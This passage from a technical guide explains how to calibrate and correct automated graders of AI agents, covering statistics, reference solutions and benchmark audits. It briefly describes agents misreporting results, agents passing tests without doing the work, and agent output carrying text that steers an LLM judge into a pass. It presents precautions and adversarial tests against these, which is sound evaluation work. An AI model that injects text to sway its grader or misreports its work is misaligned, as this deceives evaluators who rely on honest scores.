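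But the annotators had already read the verifier's argument when they gave those grades. Kappa between the verifier's grades and their independent grades was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators. The verifier failed 62% of the trials that the annotators had passed.

The annotators may have been too lenient at first. They changed 34 outcome grades, 31 of them from success to failure, and some of the corrections look right. In one trial, the agent found a list of maps but never gave it to the user. In another, the search results showed a cheaper car than the one the agent chose. Still, people who read a detailed argument for a verdict may accept it even when it is wrong. Giving annotators some deliberately wrong verdicts would show how often that happens. Until then, 0.39 is the safer figure to quote for agreement with independent human grades. Both sets also come from one small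 agent model, Fara-7B, and a stronger agent's mistakes may be harder to spot.

### Why people agree less about process

On the outside set, the two annotators' independent grades had a kappa of 0.57 for the outcome and 0.45 for whether the process was good. When the researchers instead converted the annotators' process scores to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.8, kappa was 0.36. The threshold accounts for part of this disagreement, since scores of 0.78 and 0.82 are nearly the same but one fails and the other passes. Two annotators' scores differed by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to often fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

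The threshold can't explain the 0.45, because that figure comes from direct yes-or-no answers. To grade the outcome, annotators can compare the end of the trial with the request. To grade the process, they have to decide whether the agent tried hard enough before giving up, and whether an obstacle was outside its control. Rosset and colleagues count a login page without a password as uncontrollable, and giving up after one failed attempt as the agent's fault. Many cases fall between these two. The verifier's agreement with people was also lower for process than for outcome, at 0.43 on the outside set.

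### Changes made by an AI agent

Rosset and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 improve the verifier on its own. Claude started without any of Rosset's prompts, and the verifier reached a kappa of about 0.55 in roughly a day. Claude mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual failures, whereas Rosset had turned such failures into general rules, such as separating trivial flaws from critical ones. In a second experiment, Claude started from Rosset's best version, and any change that increased false passes was undone.

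| Change | Decision | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the instructions for outcome verdicts | Undone | Process false-pass rate of 8.8% |
| Ask whether a reasonable user would find the result useful, and test exactly what the user asked for | Kept | Fixed more than ten false fails |
| Add rules about product variants and match cases to worked examples (three attempts) | Undone | More false passes |
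| Show the rubric score to the call that decides the outcome, and require a specific critical fault to override a score of 95% or more | Kept | Largest single improvement |
| Accept a brief final message if the agent correctly stopped at checkout, along with other rules | Undone, then kept | Kappa fell at first |
| Make the judge check named rules before its verdict | Kept | Reduced cases where the judge ignored a rule in its long prompt |

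Kappa for the outcome was noisy, varying between 0.64 and 0.71 with identical prompts. Claude removed the checkout rule because kappa had fallen, then measured the unchanged verifier again and found that the earlier, higher kappa had been lucky. It then restored the rule. The false-pass rule was also fragile. The published rates are consistent with only 34 trials having a failed process. If so, some decisions depended on a single trial. Developers who tune a judge need to run each version several times and keep some graded trials out of the tuning. Claude's version eventually beat Rosset's best kappa, but on the same 140 trials used for tuning.

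### The agent's own account

An agent's claim that it succeeded can lead a judge to pass a failed run. To prevent this, WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer, while the WebVoyager judge includes it. When both used GPT-5.2, WebJudge passed slightly fewer failed runs (7% against 10%) but failed more successful ones (57% against 44%). The judges also differ in other ways, so the final answer may not be the cause. But leaving it out is clearly a problem when the user asked for information, because the judge then needs to grade the answer itself.

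The Universal Verifier keeps the agent's answer and checks it against the screenshots. It scores the rubric once without screenshots and once with them, which exposes claims that hold up in only one pass. It penalises claims that the screenshots contradict, claims with no basis in any screenshot, and conclusions that the agent reached without looking at everything it needed. In one trial, an agent reported that a model improved on an image-captioning measure by 6.2%, when the page it had opened showed 2.8%. But an agent may fairly report that there is no online booking if it searched every relevant page and found no booking button.

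In the refund task, a judge that reads "I've refunded your $60" but has no refund record to check it against should answer "Unknown".

Text in an agent's output can also influence a judge more directly. The judge receives its instructions and the agent's work in the same prompt, so it may follow a sentence in the work as if the developer had written it. The sentence might be a claim that the work meets every requirement, or an instruction on how to grade it. The agent may have copied the text from a web page without intending to influence the judge.

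Several precautions reduce the risk. The prompt should clearly mark where the agent's material begins and ends, and instruct the judge to treat everything inside as evidence. The harness can leave out any text the criterion doesn't need, including the agent's comments on its own performance. It can also use one model call to extract specific facts, such as the amount the agent promised, and pass only those facts to the call that decides the verdict. None of these precautions is a guarantee, so code should decide whatever it can, because an agent's arguments can't change a program's verdict (Shi et al.).

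Developers should then test the judge with submissions designed to mislead it, as Starace and colleagues also urge. They can take trials that human graders have failed, add text that praises the work or addresses the judge, and have the judge grade both versions several times. If the altered versions pass more often, the judge is responding to the added text, because the work hasn't changed.

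## Calibrating automated graders against human judgement

To find out how often a judge is wrong about ordinary work, developers have people grade some of the same trials and compare the verdicts, which researchers call *calibration*. Adding praise to a failed trial can't show this because it tests only one weakness. Graders written as code need calibration too. The comparison gives the grader's sensitivity (the share of truly successful trials that it passes) and specificity (the share of truly failed trials that it fails), which developers can use to correct the grader's pass rate.

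### Choosing and labelling the trials

Suppose the shop has run its refund agent 1,000 times and a judge has graded every trial, but the managers have time to read only 200. Their sample should include easy and difficult refunds, every version of the agent that the shop wants to compare, and both trials the judge passed and trials it failed. A sample of only failed trials can reveal false fails but not false passes. The WebArena review that raised GPT-5.5's score had this limitation.

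Sampling by verdict is useful, but it distorts the error rates unless the managers correct for this. Suppose the agent succeeded in 200 of the 1,000 trials. The judge passed 180 of these, along with 160 of the 800 failures, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 80%. If the managers read 100 of the judge's 340 passes and 100 of its 660 fails, they will find about 53 true successes among the passes and 3 among the fails. Counting these labels without weights gives a sensitivity of 53/56, or 95%, and a specificity of 97/144, or 67%. Both are wrong because the judge's passes make up half of the sample but only a third of the trials. The managers should count each sampled pass as 3.4 trials and each sampled fail as 6.6, which brings the estimates back to 90% and 80%. A simple random sample needs no weights, but it contains few successes if the agent rarely succeeds.

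The managers should grade without seeing the judge's verdict, since people who have read a judge's argument tend to shift towards its conclusion. When Rosset and colleagues used outside annotators to check their Universal Verifier, the annotators first practised on ten trials with known answers. Two annotators then graded each trial independently, and a third settled disagreements.

### Tuning on some tasks and measuring on others

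Developers usually want to improve the judge as well as measure it, so they need to split the labelled trials into a tuning set and a measurement set. Splitting by task is safer than splitting by trial. If eight trials of the kettle refund are split between the two sets, a rule added to the judge's prompt for the kettle will also raise the judge's measured accuracy, even if the rule is useless for other refunds. Once a developer changes the judge in response to results on the measurement set, that set has become tuning data, and the next measurement needs newly labelled trials.

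In the RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) show why the final measurement needs real work with human grades. They used software to optimise the judges' instructions against examples that language models had written and graded, then tested the judges on HarmBench, a set of human-graded chatbot responses to harmful requests. GPT-4.1's average error was about 10% of the grading scale with the original instructions and 47% with the optimised ones. The same procedure left GPT-4.1 mini's error almost unchanged. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimised instructions fitted the artificial examples too closely.

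After measuring the judge against human verdicts, someone should read the cases where the two disagree. The judge may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the task may allow both verdicts. In one of Rosset and colleagues' trials, an agent listed the services available at several UPS pick-up points. An annotator gave it credit because the services sounded normal for UPS, then realised that none of them appeared in the screenshots.

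If people correct such labels by rechecking only the trials on which the human grader and the judge disagreed, every correction moves the labels towards the judge's grades, and mistakes that both made remain. A fairer check also regrades a random sample of the trials on which they agreed.

Calibration has to be repeated when the agent, the tasks or the judge changes. The WebVoyager judge, running on GPT-4o, wrongly passed 45% of failed trials on one set of web tasks and 60% on another, although the same agent attempted both sets. Different people graded the two sets, which may explain part of the difference. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 reduced the rate on the second set to 28%. A developer who kept using the old error rate after either change would correct the results by the wrong amount.

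### Correcting a reported pass rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Write θ for the agent's true success rate, r for the pass rate the grader reports, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity. The grader passes a share q₁ of the successes and a share 1 − q₀ of the failures, so on average:

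r = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms in θ gives:

r = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (r + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Take the shop's judge, with q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.80. If it reports 34%, the corrected rate is (0.34 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.14 / 0.70, or 20%. If it reports 83% for a better agent, the corrected rate is 0.63 / 0.70, or 90%. The raw score was 14 points too high for the weak agent and 7 points too low for the strong one. A weak agent produces many failures that the judge can wrongly pass, and a strong agent produces many successes that it can wrongly fail. The two kinds of error cancel when:

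θ = (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁)

For this judge, that happens at a success rate of about 67%.

If both agents have the same q₀ and q₁, the raw scores still rank them correctly, provided that the judge is better than chance and there are enough trials. The correction then changes only the size of the gap, here from 49 points to the true 70.

Lee and colleagues tested the formula on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1 mini judged the same pairs. The researchers used a random 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to check the result, and repeated this 100 times. The judge's raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero.

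### How certain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate is uncertain because the developer has a limited number of trials and a limited number of human labels. Let n be the number of trials behind r, m₀ the number of labelled trials that people failed, and m₁ the number that people passed. If the labelled trials are separate from the n trials, the approximate variance is:

Var(θ) = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

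Suppose the 34% comes from 400 new trials, and the error rates come from 100 human-passed and 100 human-failed trials. The three terms in the square brackets are then 0.000561, 0.001024 and 0.000036. Dividing their sum by 0.70² gives a variance of 0.0033 and a standard error of 5.8 points, so the 95% interval around 20% is about 9% to 31%. For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count and slightly shifts the centre. This version gives an interval of about 7% to 30%.

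The human-failed labels account for 63% of the variance, the 400 trials for 35% and the human-passed labels for 2%. This agent fails 80% of its trials, so a small error in the false-pass rate affects most of them. For the agent with a 90% success rate, the human-passed labels would account for about two-thirds of the variance. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then choosing how many more labels of each kind to collect. For the weak agent, their rule would divide 200 labels into roughly 147 failures and 53 passes, but this narrows the interval only to about 10% to 30%.

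The formula also treats the trials as independent. If the 400 trials are eight attempts at each of 50 tasks, one badly worded task can cause eight related errors, so the real interval is wider.

A developer should also check whether using the judge improves the estimate. If the managers ignored the judge and graded 200 random trials of the agent themselves, the 95% interval around 20% would be about 14% to 26%. That is half as wide as the corrected judge's interval, for the same number of human labels.

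Lee and colleagues work out when a calibrated judge does better than this, assuming it can grade unlimited trials. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, each must exceed about 85% for the judge to have any advantage, even for an agent that succeeds half the time. At 90% each, the judge helps if the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of chat comparisons.

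The correction is therefore useful mostly because a developer can reuse the labels. A shop that tests a new version of its agent every week can't have managers grade 200 trials each time, but it can apply the same q₀ and q₁ to every version as long as they remain accurate.

### When the correction fails

If q₀ + q₁ is close to 1, the judge is barely better than chance, and the formula divides by a number close to zero. Small errors in the labels then produce large changes in the corrected rate. A developer can see this problem in the calibration data, but a change in the judge's error rates is much harder to notice.

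For example, the old refund agent might usually have failed by sending no money, which the judge caught 80% of the time. The new agent always sends the money but sometimes uses the wrong payment method, and the judge catches only 40% of these failures. If the new agent succeeds in 70% of trials, the judge passes 81% of all trials, made up of 63% that succeeded and 18% that failed. Correcting the 81% using the formula and the old specificity of 80% gives 87%, which is even further from the true rate of 70%.

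Rosset and colleagues' results contain a likely real example. They ran the Universal Verifier on trials of two agents on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, and treated its verdicts as correct in order to measure the benchmark's own judge. The last row of the table applies the error rates from the small model Fara-7B to both agents:

| | Fara-7B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 298 | 276 |
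| Pass rate from the benchmark's judge | 32% | 62% |
| Success rate from the Universal Verifier | 16% | 49% |
| Judge's false-pass rate | 23% | 49% |
| Judge's false-fail rate | 17% | 24% |
| Pass rate corrected with Fara-7B's error rates | 15% | 65% |

The correction necessarily works for Fara-7B, because the error rates come from its trials. For GPT-5, it moves the score from 62% to 65%, further from the reference of 49%. Perhaps GPT-5's failures looked more convincing than Fara-7B's. But the Universal Verifier also wrongly fails some successful trials, and if the benchmark's judge passed them, they count here as false passes. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but they are a good reason to check one agent's error rates before applying them to another.

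The check doesn't need many labels. If managers fail 30 of the new refund agent's trials and the judge failed only 12 of those, a specificity of 80% is no longer believable. Lee and colleagues suggest extending their method by estimating q₀ and q₁ separately for groups in which the judge may behave differently, such as short and long reports, then correcting each group and combining the results. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* proves that, for judges that compare two answers, a calibration method can give a tighter limit on the bias in a group if the developer specifies which answers belong to it. Neither approach helps with a kind of mistake that nobody has labelled yet.

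Wrong human labels also lead to a wrong correction. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 40% of trials and the judge is perfect, but the people who label the trials pass every success and 10% of the failures, or 46% of all trials. The judge then appears to have missed 6 of every 46 trials they passed, so its measured sensitivity is 87%. The formula raises the judge's correct score of 40% to 46%, which is the labelers' pass rate, including their mistakes.

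*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of expert-graded web trials for testing judges, but even its labels may contain errors of this kind. Rosset and colleagues had one expert re-examine 30 trials that its annotators had passed, and the expert considered 8 of them failures. In one of these, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

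Eight in 30 is 27%, but with so few trials the true share could plausibly be from 14% to 44%. This share is also not directly comparable to a false-pass rate, because it is measured against the annotators' passes instead of the true failures. The expert followed Rosset and colleagues' own rules for success, so some of the eight may reflect a stricter standard. The dataset can still be useful, but small differences between judges on it may not mean much.

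### Prediction-powered inference

If people label a random sample of the same trials that the judge graded, there is a simpler method that doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. *Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, starts with the judge's pass rate on all the trials and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all trials + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on labelled trials

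A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Suppose the judge passes 34% of all trials. In the labelled sample, it passes 38% and the managers pass 23%, a difference of 15 percentage points. The PPI estimate is therefore 34% − 15% = 19%. This is lower than the 23% from the human labels alone because the judge passed a larger share of the sample than of all trials, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than average.

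PPI can be biased if the labelled trials have a different success rate from the new ones. The shop's judge scores the weak agent 14 points too high. Subtracting the same 14 points from the strong agent's 83% would give 69%, but its true rate is 90%. Lee and colleagues found this bias in simulations that changed only the success rate, not the judge's error rates, while their own formula remained unbiased. PPI is therefore better when people can label some of the trials under evaluation, and the sensitivity and specificity formula is better when a developer has to reuse old labels.

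A refined version, PPI++, also weights the judge's verdicts. If they predict the human verdicts poorly, the weight is small and the estimate stays close to the human average. With the best weight and very many judged trials, the estimate's variance is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. For the shop's judge on the weak agent, ρ² is about 0.35, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give at most the precision of about 307 human labels alone.

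*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a judge is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By this rule, the shop's judge is borderline, even though 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity seem respectable.

Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies PPI to small evaluations. It corrects averages, their intervals and nine common statistical tests. These include the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two agents on the same tasks by ranking the differences in their scores, and the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares scores from separate groups. Small samples make the judge's weight in PPI++ unstable, so the package shrinks the weight towards a more stable value and accounts for the weight's uncertainty. It reports no statistics if there are fewer than 15 human labels.

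The software's minimum of 15 labels is too low to be a sensible target. With 25 labels and no judge, a 20% success rate is uncertain by about 16 percentage points in either direction. A judge with a ρ² of 0.4 would reduce this to about 12 points at best, so a team with so few labels could detect only large differences between agents.

Arawjo warns mainly against running statistical tests on raw judge scores and justifying this by the judge's high agreement with people. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". For pass-or-fail verdicts, high agreement as measured by Cohen's kappa didn't remove the risk entirely.

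Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of trials, and the judge correctly passes 95% of each agent's successes. It also catches 95% of agent A's failures but only 85% of agent B's, perhaps because B writes longer reports. The judge agrees with people on 93% of trials overall, but its pass rates are 59% for A and 63% for B. With 5,000 trials of each agent, B would appear significantly better in a standard test. Running more trials would only make this false result look more certain. To correct it, the developer needs human labels for both agents.

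### How accurate measured judges have been

AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 trials by agents running on four models, across five benchmarks of web tasks. Six experts graded whether each trial succeeded. Lù and colleagues then tested 12 judges on the same trials and reported *precision*, the share of the trials a judge passed that the experts also passed. Of the 12, a GPT-4o judge that read the agent's reasoning and actions along with a text version of the final page had the highest precision, 69.8%. It passed 83.1% of the trials the experts judged successful. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders had a higher precision, 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the successful trials.

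Lù and colleagues chose precision because it is useful to someone who plans to train a model on the trials that a judge passes. But precision, which equals θq₁/r, is a poor description of the judge because it also depends on the agent. The shop's judge has a precision of 53% on the weak agent and 98% on the strong one, with identical error rates. A judge with 70% precision on AgentRewardBench could therefore have higher or lower precision on another agent's trials, even if the judge hasn't changed. The GPT-4o judge's precision ranged from 63% on two of the benchmarks to 95% on WorkArena, a set of basic office-software tasks.

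A judge that is fairly accurate about success may be very inaccurate on another criterion. Lù and colleagues used a GPT-4o mini judge to check whether the agent had caused unwanted side effects. When the judge flagged side effects, experts agreed only about 7% of the time. Developers therefore need to calibrate every criterion they intend to use. These judges ran on models from early 2025 or before, so current models may well do better.

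Starace and colleagues tested the PaperBench judge on attempts to replicate research papers that human experts had already graded requirement by requirement. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (another name for sensitivity) and ranges from 0 to 1. For precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

PaperBench compared model judges with human graders using F1 scores, averaged so that a large group wouldn't dominate. Random verdicts scored 0.49, GPT-4o 0.73, o3-mini 0.83 and o1 0.84. GPT-4o also cost more than o3-mini, at about $120 per paper against $66, so comparing several models saved money and improved the grades. However, an F1 score doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, so a developer can't use it to correct a PaperBench score.

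Dev and colleagues measured how far models' grades were from experts' grades on average, as a share of the grading scale. They tested five models and several ways of instructing them on 235 school essays, 48 answers to biology questions, 596 HarmBench responses and one set of agent tasks, TwistDNA. In TwistDNA, an agent has to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's programming interface. Experts graded 70 trials on a scale from 0 to 6.

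On these trials, GPT-4.1's average error was 3.8% of the scale, or 0.23 points, when it applied the whole rubric in one call, and 8.6% when it graded each item in a separate call. This is evidence against Anthropic's advice to separate the calls, at least for this rubric. On the biology questions, separate calls helped some of the smaller models, so developers should test both designs on their own tasks.

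A small average error can also be misleading. With the automatically optimised instructions, four different models had the same error on TwistDNA, 18.8%, as would happen if they all gave nearly every trial the same score. If so, a grader that can't tell good work from bad would still be within about 19% of the experts on average. The error of a constant score is therefore a useful baseline to report alongside any judge's error.

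The RAND study also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts, though with only three people on each of two benchmarks. On essays, GPT-4.1's grades were closer to the experts' grades than the non-experts' were. On biology questions, the difference was not statistically significant after allowing for differences between individual graders. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the non-experts. Non-experts didn't grade the agent trials, so the comparison may not extend to agents.

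### Why human agreement is the yardstick

Experts disagree with each other, so no judge can agree with all of them. In AgentRewardBench, a second expert graded one agent's WebArena trials, and the two verdicts on success matched in 89.3% of them. Suppose each expert is right with probability a and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

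An agreement of 89.3% between the two experts implies that each expert's accuracy, a, is about 94%. Even a perfect judge would then agree with either expert only about 94% of the time, and a judge that agreed with one expert 89% of the time would do as well as the other expert.

A fixed target such as 90% agreement makes little sense across different tasks. GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time when comparing two pieces of professional work. An automated grader that agreed with them 70% of the time would be about as reliable as another expert, but 70% would be a poor result on AgentRewardBench.

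A judge's agreement with people can be compared fairly with people's agreement with each other only if both are measured the same way. Suppose three people and a judge are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Any two of the people agree on 82% of trials. But the majority verdict of the three is right 97% of the time, so the judge agrees with it on 88% of trials. The judge appears to be better than the people, although it is no more accurate than any of them. Rosset and colleagues' comparison has this weakness, because they compared the Universal Verifier with the annotators' combined verdict but compared the annotators with each other individually.

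A grader can also agree with humans as often as they agree with each other and still produce an inaccurate score. The Universal Verifier reached that level of agreement with the outside annotators' final grades, but it failed 31% of the trials they had passed and passed 8% of those they had failed. Developers should therefore publish a grader's sensitivity and specificity next to its agreement figure, so that readers can correct the score themselves.

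## Reference solutions: what they prove about a task and its grader

Measuring a grader's sensitivity and specificity takes many trials and a lot of human grading. Developers can find some faults before they run any agent by giving the grader work whose correct verdict they already know. They usually use a *reference solution*, a known working solution to the task. It can be a finished product, such as a repaired program, or a script that completes the task in the environment, which Zhu and colleagues call an oracle solver.

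Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, saying it proves that the task is solvable and verifies that the graders are correctly configured. Both claims need qualifying. A reference solution shows that the task can be solved, provided it runs in the agent's environment with the agent's tools and time limit. But its author usually knows more than the agent does. If the instructions don't specify where to save a script, as happened in Terminal-Bench, the author will still save it in the right place, so the reference solution will pass while an agent that follows the instructions may fail.

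A passing reference solution shows only that the grader accepts at least one correct solution. This rules out a grader that fails every submission, perhaps because of a typo in the answer key, but the grader could still pass every submission or accept only the reference.

### Five checks on one small task

To detect those two faults, the developer also needs attempts that should fail and a correct solution that doesn't resemble the reference. A fuller test has five parts:

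1. The reference passes.
2. An empty attempt, in which the agent does nothing, fails.
3. A near-miss, which contains one realistic mistake, fails.
4. A different correct solution passes.
5. Repeat runs of the same attempt get the same verdict.

Zhu and colleagues' checklist covers much of this, but in separate items for different kinds of grader.

Suppose the kettle shop wants a list of orders that customers can still return. The task asks the agent to write a program that reads the shop's order file and saves the order numbers of all orders from the last 30 days, including those exactly 30 days old, to `eligible.txt`. The developer writes a reference program, runs it, and keeps its output as the answer key. The grader runs the agent's program and compares `eligible.txt` with the key, character by character.

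| Attempt | Correct verdict | Grader's verdict | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program | Pass | Pass | | |
| No program | Fail | Pass | The developer's own run left `eligible.txt` behind | Delete the file before each trial |
| Program that omits orders exactly 30 days old | Fail | Pass | The data contains no such order | Add orders that are 30 and 31 days old |
| Program that lists the newest orders first | Pass | Fail | The key uses the reference's order, which the instructions don't mention | Sort both lists before comparing them |
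| Reference program, run again the next day | Pass | Fail | The program uses the current date, and one order is now too old | Set a fixed date in the environment |

The reference solution passed even though the grader has four faults. Ten repeat runs on the same afternoon would have given the same result, so the developer should also run it on different dates and computers.

A repair can introduce a new fault, so the developer should rerun all five checks after each one. For example, if the grader compared the lists as sets, the order of the lines would no longer matter, but a program that wrote every order number twice would also pass, because sets ignore duplicates.

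One near-miss covers only one mistake. Developers can collect more from failed trials, or create them by making small changes to the reference, such as replacing "at most 30" with "less than 30", which software testers call mutation testing. Different correct solutions are harder to produce, because the author of the reference tends to think of the same approach again. A colleague who has seen only the instructions is better placed to write one, and any questions the colleague asks will show what the instructions leave out.

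Sometimes no grader can reject the near-miss. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent has to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. In the task's isolated environment, ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result. A better test script can't help, so the developer has to change the environment.

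### Practice in SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench

SWE-bench takes its reference solutions from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each reference, called the *gold patch*, is the code change that a project's developers made to resolve a bug report. The tests that came with that change become part of the grader.

Some of the tests fail until the bug is fixed, so this construction tests the grader on an empty attempt as well as on the reference solution. It doesn't include a near-miss or a second correct solution. Repeat runs of the original benchmark could also give different results, because some tests failed spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench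 Verified.

Terminal-Bench's developers also test whether the grader rejects bad work. Zhong and colleagues report that during the audit of version 2.0, an agent tried once on each task to pass without doing the work, and people reviewed the transcripts. A single attempt can easily miss a fault.

For their own experiments, Zhong and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash attempt each of 100 Terminal-Bench tasks up to four times, and kept the 77 it passed at least once. A pass by a model that has seen only the instructions is better evidence than a pass by the task author's reference solution, because it suggests that the instructions are sufficient. But this filter also removes sound tasks that are too hard for the model.

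### No passes in 100 attempts

Repeated failure by a very capable model can be a warning sign. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that if a frontier model never passes a task in many trials, such as 100, the task is usually broken. If the model's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no passes in 100 is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

A model that succeeds on 3% of attempts has about a 5% chance of failing all 100, so a model that never passes probably has a success rate below 3%. At a 1% success rate, the chance of failing every attempt rises to 37%, so a very hard but sound task could easily produce the same result. Anthropic bases the rule on experience and doesn't report how often the task was at fault.

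The rule works best for deciding which transcripts to read. If the trials contain different, plausible solutions that all fail the same test, the problem is probably the grader. If the model never gets close and a second person can solve the task from the instructions, the task may simply be hard. Zhu and colleagues also suggest comparing results across tasks, because consistent failure on easy tasks may mean that those tasks are impossible, and success only on hard tasks may mean that the agent has found a shortcut.

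A broken task can also have a pass rate above zero. GPT-5.2 passed 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the bug report didn't mention, apparently because the model had been trained on information about a later version of the software.

### Tests that fit only the reference

The tests in SWE-bench Verified often require details of the gold patch that the agent cannot know. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description.

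In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One of these problems came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. According to the bug report, the diagrams should include type hints, which label the kind of data a program expects. The gold patch added a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A patch that fixed the diagrams without a function of that name would fail before any test checked a diagram.

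In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One example involves a function in the mathematics library SymPy that solves xⁿ ≡ a (mod p), meaning that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The description mentioned only one bug, that the function missed the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. But the original developers had fixed two other reported bugs in the same change, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug in the description but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

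In both examples, the gold patch passes and an empty attempt fails. A second solution, written from the description alone, would have exposed the problem.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, and unfair tests make failure more likely. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't examine the other 362. An agent that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time, 80.9%. The audit is also a poor guide to false passes, because models tend to pass problems whose tests accept bad patches, so those problems were less likely to be selected.

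METR checked failed patches as part of its study with software maintainers and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution on only 1 of 27 tasks. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because METR asked whether particular failed patches were correct, while OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a correct patch. A model's patch may be wrong even on a task whose tests could reject a correct one.

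OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July, after a second audit estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Only these received a detailed review, in two ways:

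- AI agents inspected each project's code and ran its tests several times, then a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five engineers reviewed each task, first on their own and then with the automated analysis available. This found 249, or 34.1%.

The 30% estimate lies between the two. It doesn't account for possible faults in the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag. The engineers' final labels were also not fully independent of the automated analysis, although they were stricter than the agent review.

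Models can pass some of the broken tasks. Frontier models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% passes 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Some of these passes probably came from tests that checked too little, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent review in 4.1%. Models may also have guessed or remembered details that the instructions left out. These faults can make a score overstate or understate a model's ability, so subtracting 30 points wouldn't correct it.

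OpenAI attributes many of the faults to the way these benchmarks reuse old code changes. Developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions that the agent never sees. The benchmark's developers can make the task fair by rewriting the tests to check only behaviour. They can also add any required names to the instructions, but this gives away part of the solution.

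### Wrong references and mismatched instructions

For a question with a short answer, the reference solution is often the answer key itself. Checking that it passes then proves almost nothing, because the key always matches itself. If the key is wrong, the grader fails correct answers and passes answers with the same mistake.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, needed a large correction in 2026, even though expert mathematicians had written and reviewed the problems. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported. The organisation then had people check the results. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version released on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

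| | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest problems | 12 | 7 | 43 |

The 42% counts problems with any kind of error, not just wrong answer keys. A problem can also be faulty because its statement leaves out an assumption, and its key may still be right for the problem the author intended. Assuming that 42% of the verdicts were false would therefore be the wrong way to correct old scores.

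To find a wrong answer key, someone has to solve the problem without seeing the key. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Models can reduce this work by solving each problem several times. An expert should first check the problems where the models' answers agree with one another but not with the key. The expert still has to decide whether the key is wrong, because the models may share a mistake.

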